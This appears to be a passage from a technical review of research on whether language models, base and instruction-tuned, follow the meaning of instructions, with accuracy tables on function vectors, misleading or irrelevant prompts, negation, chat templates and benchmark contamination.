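| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 15 | 71 | 77 | 75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 11 | 83 | 86 | 79 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | 13 | 58 | 66 | 74 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 7 | 77 | 81 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13 | 77 | 82 | 82 |
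| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 8 | 85 | 89 | 85 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 17 | 82 | 86 | 73 |
| OLMo-2-7B, tuned | 15 | 84 | 87 | 77 |

On average, the five best instructions raised the base models' scores by 37 to 66 points. The average gain on Llama-3.1-8B was 64 points, and the best single instruction did as well as ten demonstrations. On Llama-2-7B, an older model, the best instruction scored 8 points lower than the demonstrations.

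All the tuned models did slightly worse than their base versions on the bare question. Perhaps a tuned model treats "Egypt" as a request for information and starts a sentence about the country.

### An ambiguous task is not a missing ability

Even a model that can do every task would get most of the questions without instructions wrong. Depending on the task, the right answer to "Q: small A:" could be "large" (the antonym), "little" (a synonym), "petit", "klein" or "pequeño" (translations), "Small" (the word capitalized), "S" (its first letter, capitalized) or "5" (its length). A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can be right on only one of these eight tasks, so it averages at most 12.5% over them. More generally, if $k$ tasks share an input and all have different answers, such a model can average at most $1/k$ on that input.

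Guessing could also account for much of the bare score. A program that picked a random word from every list, and failed the other 26 tasks completely, would average

$$\frac{12\times\tfrac13+12\times\tfrac15}{50}=12.8\%,$$

which is what Llama-3.1-8B scored. The model may not have been guessing in this way, but a score of 13% is no evidence that it can do any of the tasks.

The scores also give a rough estimate of how much an instruction helps a model identify the task. If we assume that ten demonstrations make the task completely clear, Llama-3.1-8B's score of 82% with them measures its ability. As explained earlier, a score is roughly the weight the model puts on the right task times its ability. Given only the question, then, the model puts a weight of about 0.16 on the right task (0.13 divided by 0.82). The five best instructions raise that weight to about 0.93. The estimate is rough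 because ten demonstrations don't always bring out everything a model can do. For example, OLMo-2-7B scored 9 points higher with instructions than with demonstrations.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly after ten demonstrations, then asked them again with no demonstrations or instruction. Averaged over six tasks, the base model GPT-J got 5.5% right, and the base version of Llama-2-70B got 8.2%. Missing knowledge can't explain these low scores, because each model had already answered the same questions correctly.

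Demonstrations can also leave a task ambiguous, as Tong and colleagues' country and city pairs did. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked a model to pick the even number from a pair. When the demonstrations were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, it was right 94% of the time. When they reversed the second pair, to [4, 3] → 4, the demonstrations also fit "pick the first number", and accuracy on the same test pairs fell to 0%. The model could still recognize even numbers, but the scoring accepted only one of the two reasonable readings.

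*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "task ambiguity" for cases like these, where more than one task fits the instructions and examples. The paper distinguishes this from an ambiguous input, where the task is clear but the input doesn't settle the answer. For example, if the task is to say whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", the answer could be the nurse or the doctor.

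Some evidence suggests that a model computes information for several tasks at once when the prompt leaves the task open. In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example "Donald Trump, label:", which a model is likely to complete with "President" when the intended label is "Male". They then tested film reviews on Llama-3.2-1B, whose internal state at each token is a list of 2,048 numbers. Partway through the model, they inserted a filter that kept only a few directions in that state and discarded the rest. They also stopped the last token from drawing on the rest of the prompt after that point, so the model could use only what was already in the filtered state. With a filter that kept two directions, accuracy rose far above its near-zero starting point.

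However, they had trained the filter on the correct labels. In one variant, they retrained its output half to produce "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative", and it still reached 84%. Nobody would expect a model to produce that code by itself. The experiment is good evidence that the model had computed the review's sentiment, but weaker evidence that it was ready to output it.

### How far the test favored instructions

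The instructions in Davidson and colleagues' test were much better than what users typically write. They showed solved examples of each task to Llama-3.1-405B, a model about 50 times the size of the largest one tested, and asked it for ten instructions. They repeated this 20 times for short instructions and 20 times for longer ones, which gave up to about 200 of each kind per task. For every model and task, they then kept the five instructions with the highest accuracy on a training set. They did not select the demonstrations this way, so comparisons between the two columns favor instructions.

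They also dropped six classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics, because the generated instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. Demonstrations show that form automatically. Instructions would probably have scored lower if these tasks had been included.

Some of the discarded instructions were probably very bad. When the task was to pick a concept out of a list of objects, the large model's suggestions included finding the adverb or adjective, and finding the verb. Wording can matter a lot even when the instruction is correct. Yang and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model's accuracy on antonyms could differ by a factor of four between prompts.

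The gains are still real. The final scores come from questions that weren't used to choose the instructions, and on Llama-3.1-8B the best five instructions averaged only 5 points below the single best one. The results show that well-chosen instructions can get a base model to do the intended task, but not how often an ordinary request would.

### Supplying the task without any words

If the bare question fails because the task is unclear, supplying the task in some other way should fix the problem. Todd and colleagues did this by adding a list of numbers, which they call a function vector, to the model's internal state. Davidson and colleagues extended the method from demonstrations to instructions.

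The method relies on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total. Each head produces a vector, which the model adds to its running state.

First, the researchers collect prompts $P_t$ for a task $t$ that the model answers correctly, such as "Map country names to their capitals" followed by various countries. They record the output $a_h(p)$ of each head $h$ at the last token of each prompt $p$ and take the average:

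$$\bar a_h^{\,t}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_h(p).$$

Davidson and colleagues used 100 prompts per task. Averaging over prompts about many countries mostly removes what is specific to any one country, such as Egypt or Japan, and keeps what the prompts have in common.

Next, they find out which heads matter. They take a prompt $\tilde p$ that doesn't convey the task, replace one head's output with its average from the successful prompts, and measure how much the probability of the right answer $y$ goes up:

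$$s_h=p\left(y\mid\tilde p,\;a_h:=\bar a_h^{\,t}\right)-p\left(y\mid\tilde p\right).$$

This is the head's causal score. For demonstrations, the uninformative prompt has the answers shuffled among the questions. For instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the real instruction with text of similar length to which the model assigned about the same probability. For example, they replaced "Create an opposing term" with random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia text ("Based in Toledo ,") or an instruction for another task ("Change to past state").

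Finally, they average the scores over prompts and tasks, take the 20 highest-scoring heads and add up those heads' average outputs for the task:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\text{top }20}\bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

They run the model on the bare question and add $v_t$ to its state at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. If the model now answers "Cairo" to "Q: Egypt A:", the fact about Egypt almost certainly comes from the model itself, because the prompt doesn't contain it and the vector is an average over many countries.

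On the questions that Todd and colleagues had filtered, a vector derived from demonstrations raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama-2-70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. An antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, it produced the word's antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

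Vectors from instructions also worked, but better in tuned models than in base ones. The weak result on base Llama-3.1-8B came partly from inserting the vector at layer 11, when layer 15 worked best. Versions of OLMo-2 from several stages of tuning are public, so Davidson and colleagues could see where the improvement came from. The vectors improved after training on instruction-response pairs and again after training on preferences between responses. The last stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

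They also took instruction vectors from tuned models and inserted them into the matching base models. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the vectors raised accuracy on bare questions almost as high as they did in the tuned models. The two Llama-3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. The first three results suggest that those base models could already do the tasks and respond to the vectors. Tuning seems to have made them better at turning an instruction into such a vector.

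### Do instructions and demonstrations work through the same parts?

By this method, the top heads for instructions and the top heads for demonstrations were mostly different. The two sets of 20 had seven heads in common in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads out of 1,024 would share 0.4 heads on average.

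The demonstration heads also had stronger effects. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the mean causal score of the top ten heads was 6.5 times as high for demonstrations as for instructions, so the information from an instruction seems to be spread over more of the model. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, perhaps because they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. Using another method on Llama 3 models, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Causal Head Gating* that instruction following and learning from demonstrations rely on separable mechanisms.

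Yang and colleagues reached a different result by looking for another kind of head. They translated each head's output into the vocabulary words it most resembled and kept the heads whose words described the task. One head in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B gives "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a product's maker. On average, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads. Base models also have these heads, usually fewer of them, but in largely the same places and with similar effects on the answers.

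These findings are compatible because the heads that name the task are largely different from those that make up function vectors. Yang and colleagues' heads are only part of the mechanism, since activating them restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. Instructions and demonstrations probably use some of the same mechanisms, but neither study establishes how much they share.

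### Does following instructions require post-training?

Davidson and colleagues write that base models can learn from demonstrations, but that following instructions requires post-training (any training after pretraining, including instruction tuning). Their accuracy table doesn't support the second claim if following an instruction means doing the task it names. Instructions raised base Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 13% to 77%, and tuning added only 8 more points. Tuning helped Llama-2-7B most, but even there it added 19 points, compared with the 45 points gained from instructions before tuning.

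A weaker version of the claim fits the data better. In all four Llama pairs, tuning raised scores more with instructions than with demonstrations (19 points versus 6 on Llama-2-7B). Tuning also moved the heads that respond only to instructions to earlier layers, about where the demonstration heads are, while the number of shared heads stayed the same. Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning creates an alternative way to work out the task from an instruction. That could well be true even if base models already have a cruder way to do it.

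"Following" an instruction may also have the stricter meaning of obeying a command. The accuracy scores can't show whether a model treats "Map country names to their capitals" as a command or as a worksheet heading.

An earlier test used instructions that look less like a heading. Tamkin and colleagues gave models sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" and told them to output X if the sentence contained, say, an outdoor location and Y otherwise. The two demonstrations that came first fit both this rule and a second one, such as whether the sentence mentioned an animal, so only the instruction identified which rule to use. In the control prompts, "[category withheld]" replaced the name of the category, so the instruction still gave the form of the answer but no longer identified the task.

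With the category withheld, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. With the full instruction, people were nearly perfect, and OpenAI's largest models trained on human feedback came close. The largest base version of GPT-3 and another base model of similar size did relatively poorly. The smaller models trained on human feedback also did poorly, so tuning wasn't enough by itself.

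The base models in this test are older than the Llama models, which may explain some of the difference. The instructions, like those Efrat and Levy gave GPT-2, also resemble little in ordinary web text.

However, some base models have seen a great deal of instruction data. Base OLMo-2-7B scored within 2 points of its tuned version when given instructions, and it was the only base model to do better with the five best instructions than with ten demonstrations. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers, in the pool for the model's mid-training. Mid-training is the last stage of pretraining. According to *OLMoE* (2024), FLAN made up 16.7% of the 100-billion-token sample used to train the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. The 7-billion-parameter model drew on the same pool, so training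 on instruction data probably contributed to its high score with instructions.

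## Is it the meaning of the instruction that helps?

Adding an instruction changes more than what a prompt means. It also makes the prompt longer, adds punctuation and separates one piece of text from the next, and any of these could raise a score. They can't explain much of the gain in Davidson and colleagues' test, because "Q: small" fits so many tasks that no irrelevant sentence could show which one to do. But most tests make the task easier to guess. A gain over the null-instruction baseline could then mean any of the following:

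- The text changes the score.
- The meaning of the text changes the score, so an unrelated sentence of the same length and form would help less.
- The model does what the text tells it to do, even when that differs from the usual task for such an input.

The gain alone establishes only that the text changes the score.

### Zoning laws and bonito flakes

Later papers on this question build on the experiment in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021). The task was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" doesn't follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet." The two possible answers were "yes" and "no", and a model was right if it gave the correct one a higher probability.

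They wrote more than 30 templates for combining the two sentences, all before testing any of them. The templates fall into five classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? |
| Moderately misleading | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? |
| Extremely misleading | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? |
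| Null | [premise] [hypothesis] |

Another irrelevant template is a warning that boiling bonito flakes for too long spoils the stock. The misleading templates are instructions to make a different judgment, which often has a different answer. In 30 training pairs that one of the researchers checked, the hypothesis followed from the premise in 17 but paraphrased it in only one. A model that followed an instruction to judge paraphrase would answer "no" almost every time and get about half the pairs wrong.

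The eight models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. Five had no instruction tuning: ALBERT (which fills in blanks instead of continuing text), GPT-3, and three sizes of T5 with extra training in continuing text. The others were two sizes of T0 and a variant called T0++, all T5 models with instruction tuning on dozens of datasets, none of them for natural language inference.

Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned every model except GPT-3 on labeled pairs in the template under test, which changed the models' parameters. They used 4 to 256 pairs for the smaller models and 16 for the 11-billion-parameter models. For GPT-3, they only put 16 labeled pairs in the prompt. The table shows average percent accuracy with 16 pairs. Guessing would score about 50.

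| Model | Instructive | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (235M) | 65.9 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 57.7 |
| T5 (770M) | 56.6 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 55.6 | 54.7 |
| T5 (3B) | 60.1 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 58.3 |
| T5 (11B) | 68.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 64.7 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 62.6 | below 50 |
| T0 (3B), tuned | 72.9 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 63.2 |
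| T0 (11B), tuned | 79.6 | 78.6 | 73.4 | 79.4 | 68.5 |
| T0++ (11B), tuned | 83.2 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 82.1 | 73.8 |

When given examples, no model did significantly better with real instructions than with irrelevant text. Misleading text sometimes did as well as real instructions. On GPT-3, for example, neither class of misleading text led to significantly different performance. The null templates did much worse than real instructions on most models, but the difference was not significant for the smallest T5 model.

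These results count against the idea that instructions help because models understand them. On the larger T0 model, a real instruction and a remark about zoning each beat the null templates by about 11 points. If both help equally, understanding the instruction can't be the reason for the gain.

But "no difference" is too strong for some of the models without instruction tuning. On the largest T5 model, real instructions scored 12.2 points above the null templates and irrelevant text scored 7.9 above them, a gap of 4.3 points. With 128 training pairs, the 3-billion-parameter T5 averaged 77.7% with real instructions and 74.7% with irrelevant text. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that a non-significant difference may still be real, and they base their argument on the differences being small. A 4.3-point gap isn't that small, and with only ten instructive templates and five irrelevant ones, the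 tests could easily have missed it.

With no examples, every model without instruction tuning scored barely above chance. GPT-3 matched the zero-shot score in OpenAI's paper only with that paper's exact prompt. It scored at chance with every other prompt, including the real instructions. These runs can't show whether base models respond to an instruction's meaning, because the models failed at the task with almost every wording.

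### What an irrelevant sentence adds

The null templates differ from the irrelevant ones in punctuation as well as words. Every irrelevant template puts the hypothesis in quotation marks and ends with a question mark, so it looks like a question about the hypothesis. Removing these marks substantially lowered the scores of ALBERT and the smaller T0, but not those of T5. ALBERT also did badly with one null template, but it did as well as with real instructions once punctuation was added to the template.

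The null templates also differ in word order. Apart from ALBERT, which had six null templates, the models had only two, and one of those put the hypothesis before the premise, which no template in the other classes did. Some of the null templates' low scores may therefore come from punctuation and word order. A null-instruction baseline should keep both unchanged, and one that did would probably have scored higher.

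People also do well with irrelevant text. In a follow-up study, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a premise, a remark and a hypothesis, and asked them to choose "Yes" or "No". When the remark was a complaint about inflections in Middle English, people judged the inference correctly 79% of the time, while T0++ scored 83% and GPT-4 scored 75%. The premise, hypothesis and answer choices seem to be enough to suggest the task without an instruction, so a good score with irrelevant text doesn't show that a model fails to read its prompt.

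Extra words may also help by marking where the answer goes, which may explain why random words raised most base models' scores in Shivagunde and colleagues' test. GPT-2 XL scored 40.4 points when the same random words followed every input, including the test item, but 0.6 when they followed only the test item. A repeated string probably works like "Sentiment:" in a template, and it doesn't need to mean anything to do so.

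### Real instructions against random words

The same experiments give a rough estimate of how much the meaning adds. The gain from a full prompt, with both the task instruction and the questions, splits into two parts:

$$s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{none}}=(s_{\text{random}}-s_{\text{none}})+(s_{\text{real}}-s_{\text{random}}),$$

where $s_{\text{none}}$ is the score with demonstrations alone and $s_{\text{random}}$ is the score with random words of the same length. The difference between random words and no words is the effect of adding text. The difference between real and random words is the effect of what the text says, along with its grammar. All figures are in points.

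| Base model | Gain from random words | Further gain from real instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | +12.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | +6.6 | +1.1 |
| Llama-7B | +3.7 | +2.9 |
| Pythia-12B | +5.6 | −0.4 |
| OPT-30B | +2.2 | +5.1 |
| OPT-66B | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.9 | +16.3 |

Almost all of GPT-2 XL's gain came from having extra text, while all of Llama-2-70B's came from the real instructions. The Llama-2-70B result is good evidence that an instruction's meaning can change a base model's score even when the prompt has examples. Size can't fully explain the difference between models, since OPT-66B is nearly as large as Llama-2-70B but gained only 3.3 points from the real instructions.

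Some of the 16.3 points may come from the lists of allowed answers in the instructions. Such a list is part of an instruction's meaning, but a model can use it without understanding the rest. Two older papers on instruction-tuned models suggest that the list matters a lot:

- Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, trained models on task descriptions with various parts missing. Without the information about labels, a 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 43.9, about the same as with no description at all (44.3). With the full description it scored 53.6.
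- Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that a model trained on little more than the lists of labels did almost as well as one trained on full descriptions. On the classification tasks, guessing at random among the allowed labels scored 42.6%, and a model tuned on one example per task scored 43%.

### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

Newer models also respond to text that seems irrelevant. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts in odd styles, such as rituals or secret briefings, with no words related to the task. They kept the prompts that scored best on training questions, had the model write variations of them, and repeated this for three rounds. Then they tested the best prompts on new questions from seven benchmarks. On Qwen3.5-27B, these prompts averaged 73.2%, compared with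 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompting methods. On the two smallest models, the prompts did slightly worse than the best standard method.

These results come mainly from instruction-tuned models. Of the four models, one is OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and two are Qwen3.5 models that *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) describes as instruction-tuned. The fourth is Llama-3.2-1B. All four received the text as a system prompt, the part of a chat prompt meant for standing instructions.

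The winning prompts are also more relevant to the task than a remark about bonito flakes. Each one tells the model to answer the question directly and in a set format, which may explain much of the advantage. With one of the standard methods, Qwen3.5-27B solved 54% of a set of grade-school math problems, but with a prompt from the search it solved 92%. Since the model could solve most of these problems, the standard method probably lost many points because of the form or length of the replies. The main comparison also has no run without a system prompt, so it doesn't show how much the winning prompts improve on the question alone.

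A further test replaced most of the wording with gibberish but kept a few English words about answering and format. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish prompts and 54.4% with readable ones, so readable wording did not improve accuracy. But when the goal was to make the model always choose option A, readable prompts succeeded 99.7% of the time and gibberish prompts only 56.7%. The readable prompts used themes of coming first, so their meaning probably influenced the model's choice.

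### When the instruction conflicts with the usual task

Even if an instruction's meaning changes the score, the model may not be following the instruction. A direct test is to ask for something other than the usual answer. Webson and Pavlick's misleading templates do this, but their examples had the ordinary inference labels, so a model that answered the misleading question would have gotten many of them wrong. When 16 labeled pairs conflict with the question, it makes sense for the model to follow the pairs.

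The zero-shot runs don't have this problem, but only the tuned models scored well enough for a comparison. When the template asked whether the text was grammatical, T0++ still judged the inference correctly 78% of the time, the same as with one of the real instructions. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

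Some evidence suggests that the meaning does matter. Without examples, T0++, whose tuning covered the most datasets, was the only model to do significantly better with real instructions than with each of the other four classes. The larger T0 also did worse with the extremely misleading templates, both with and without examples. These models didn't ignore the text, even though they often failed to follow it.

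Webson and colleagues sharpened the comparison by choosing sentence pairs for which the inference question and the misleading question had opposite answers. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and scored 0% on inference. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100% on inference, so they must have given the wrong answer to the question in the prompt. Across all the misleading prompts, GPT-4, which was instruction-tuned like the other models, behaved more like people than they did, though with a lot of variation.

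For base models, the closest evidence is from 2022. Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, asked GPT-3 and OPT models for either the correct or an incorrect answer to the same questions. On average over the two requests, the models scored about 50%. That is what they would score if the word "incorrect" had no effect. A model that picks the correct answer a fraction $a$ of the time, and makes the same choices when asked for an incorrect one, averages

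$$\frac{a+(1-a)}{2}=50\%.$$

This also explains why larger models did worse when asked for incorrect answers. A model that ignores the request scores 40% if it is right 60% of the time, but 10% if it is right 90% of the time.

However, a request can change a model's probabilities without changing which answer is most likely. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured both effects in six open models, including the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They used pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "not" added. Adding "not" raised the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one in 95% to 98% of cases. But the right answer was more likely than the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of the ordinary ones.

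So "not" can weaken a model's strong preference for "frog" over "mammal" without reversing it. Zhou and colleagues found that later layers were partly responsible, because they promoted words associated with the negated term. When the researchers blocked attention in those layers from bringing in information from most of the prompt, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same sentences to choose the best layer to start blocking from in each model. The sentences weren't instructions, but something similar may have happened in Jang and colleagues' test, where the word "incorrect" may have affected the models too weakly to change their answers.

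Recent tuned models do much better at this if they are large enough. In July 2026, Farajidizaji and Raina tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on requests for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. Using only the questions that a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, they measured how often it gave the same answer when told to do otherwise. The table shows these failure rates in percent for one dataset per request, averaged over three wordings.

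| Model | Pick a wrong option (reading comprehension) | Give the opposite sentiment (short informal texts) | Double the answer (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 95.7 | 95.7 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 98.0 | 89.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.7 | 29.5 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.1 | 20.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.2 | 2.7 | 17.7 |

When told to give the opposite sentiment, the smallest model almost always gave the correct one. It could clearly identify the sentiment, but its ordinary accuracy of 88% on this dataset was a poor guide to whether it would follow the instruction. The largest model nearly always gave the opposite sentiment, though it still failed to double the number in about one case in six. For models between these sizes, wording mattered a lot. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of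 47 points across three wordings.

Larger models did better in Farajidizaji and Raina's test but worse in Jang and colleagues' test. Instruction tuning alone can't explain the change, because Jang and colleagues' tuned models, including InstructGPT, also got worse with size. The Qwen3.5 models are newer and were trained differently at every stage. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only tuned models, and running the same requests on the base versions would help separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining.

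## Why do some base models answer best with the bare question?

A base model can continue a question in many ways, so a prompt that makes clear an answer is wanted should help. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such a prompt did help the Llama and DeepSeek base models it tested, but that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered best when given only the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained many questions followed directly by their answers, which would mean these base models had already had something close to instruction tuning.

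### Three prompts for 500 math questions

Liu and colleagues took 500 competition problems from a dataset called MATH and gave them to six base models in three forms:

- The bare question.
- The "R1 template", which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. It opens with a paragraph about a User who asks a question and an Assistant who thinks first and then answers, with tags around each part. The question follows "User:", and the prompt ends by starting the Assistant's turn.
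- Qwen's chat template, which puts the markers of Qwen's chat models around the question and adds an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then classified each response by whether it attempted an answer, however poor. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models attempted an answer more often with the R1 template than without it. The three Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer to every bare question. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest model in the test, attempted an answer to the smallest share of bare questions, and Liu and colleagues call it "a nearly pure base model".

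They also measured accuracy for two of the Qwen models on five sets of math problems. These are the average scores, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four demonstrations | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The bare question beat the four demonstrations by about 60% on both models. (One score behind these averages is almost certainly a misprint. The paper gives the 7-billion-parameter model 0.2% for bare questions on AIME 2024, a 30-question exam where a single right answer is worth 3.3%. The average of 38.2 requires 20.0%, or six right answers.)

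The model solved 69% of one problem set from the bare questions, so an inability to do the math can't explain its 0.0 under the R1 template. It may not have attempted the problems, or it may have answered in a form the grader couldn't read, but the score alone doesn't show which.

This matters for research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding right answers. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model this way with each of the three prompts. Given suitable practice questions, it reached about 40% with all of them. That was a gain of 32 points with the R1 template but only about 7 with the bare question, so most of the apparent improvement under the R1 template just made up for a bad prompt.

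### The same result on a larger Qwen model

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found the same pattern on Qwen2.5-32B, a general model rather than a math model. They compared the bare question with two versions of the Qwen chat template. Both versions included an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer, but one placed it after the question and the other before. The scores are percent correct, averaged over 8 or 32 runs.

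| Test | Bare question | Template, request after question | Template, request before question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 70.1 | 46.8 | 41.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 32.3 |

The scoring code looked first for a boxed answer, which only the templates requested. That should have favored the templates, yet the bare question scored clearly higher on MATH500 and both AIME exams. On GPQA Diamond, using the bare question made little or no difference. Perhaps the format matters less when the question lists its possible answers, or perhaps the question-answer text in Qwen's training data was mostly math.

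### Was it the instruction or the markers?

Neither experiment is a strict null-instruction baseline, because removing the template removed both the instruction and the chat markers. The markers alone could have caused the worse performance with the template.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, tested chat-template markers separately from the instruction. They ran 200 math questions with and without each model's chat template, keeping the instruction and one worked example in both cases. The template lowered accuracy on all six models, from 44.0% to 36.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 20.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3.2-3B, so the drop isn't limited to Qwen models.

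These results are only loosely comparable with Liu and colleagues'. Some of the six models had probably been post-trained, and the researchers cut off every reply after 50 tokens, which penalizes prompts that lead to longer answers. The effect also depended on the wording. Qwen3-32B fell from 40.0% to 1.0% when they added the template, but in a larger test with a different wording, it scored 51.4% with the template, higher than with any other prompt they tried.

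### Questions and answers joined as plain text

According to Liu and colleagues, Qwen's developers included question-answer pairs from their chat models' data when they pretrained Qwen2.5-Math. The hypothesis is that they joined each question $q$ to its answer $o$ as one continuous text. Ordinary next-token training on such a text maximizes

$$\log p(q,o)=\log p(q)+\log p(o\mid q).$$

The first term trains the model to predict the question, which instruction tuning normally leaves out. The second term is the instruction-tuning objective, with the bare question as the instruction. Pretraining on joined pairs would therefore include instruction tuning, but without chat markers or a line like "Answer:".

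Training on questions joined to their solutions would explain the results well. On the Bayesian account, a bare math question is strong evidence, for a model trained this way, that a solution comes next. Few of those training texts contain a paragraph about a User and an Assistant, so adding one could make a solution less likely.

Qwen's training data would confirm this most directly, but its developers have not released it. Another test is to train a model on joined question-answer pairs and see whether it comes to prefer bare questions. Liu and colleagues did part of this test with a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had extra pretraining on math text and averaged 6.0% on the five problem sets. After further training on joined pairs, its average fell to 0.14%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 20.7%, while the version without the joined pairs reached 14.8% after reinforcement learning.

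The drop to 0.14% resembles Qwen2.5-Math-7B's drop with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues used that template for reinforcement learning on the Llama models, so they probably used it to measure the 0.14% too. But they don't report this model's score on bare questions, which the hypothesis predicts would be high. Without that score, we can't rule out that the joined pairs damaged the model.

A fuller test would train two copies of one base model on the same pairs, joined as plain text for one copy and formatted with a chat template for the other. If each copy did better with the format it was trained on, that would strongly support the hypothesis.

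*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of the same name, describes a related experiment. The developers trained an unfinished base model on the same instruction data in different formats. When the data contained a chat template with special marker tokens, the model kept producing those tokens during tests, and its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 49.43% to 0. When they wrote the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02%. They attribute the fall mainly to answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

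This is good evidence that the format of instruction data can change how a base model responds to a test. But the developers varied the training format, not the test prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on plain pairs makes a model prefer bare questions.

### Could the models have seen the test questions?

A model might also do well on a bare question because its training data included that question or a very similar one. If the data contained an exact copy with no text before the question, that could explain why adding text hurts.

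Near-copies of test items are common in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of writing short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. Standard filters removed few of these matches.

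Such items can also raise scores on questions the model hasn't seen. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, although the model scored near chance on it.

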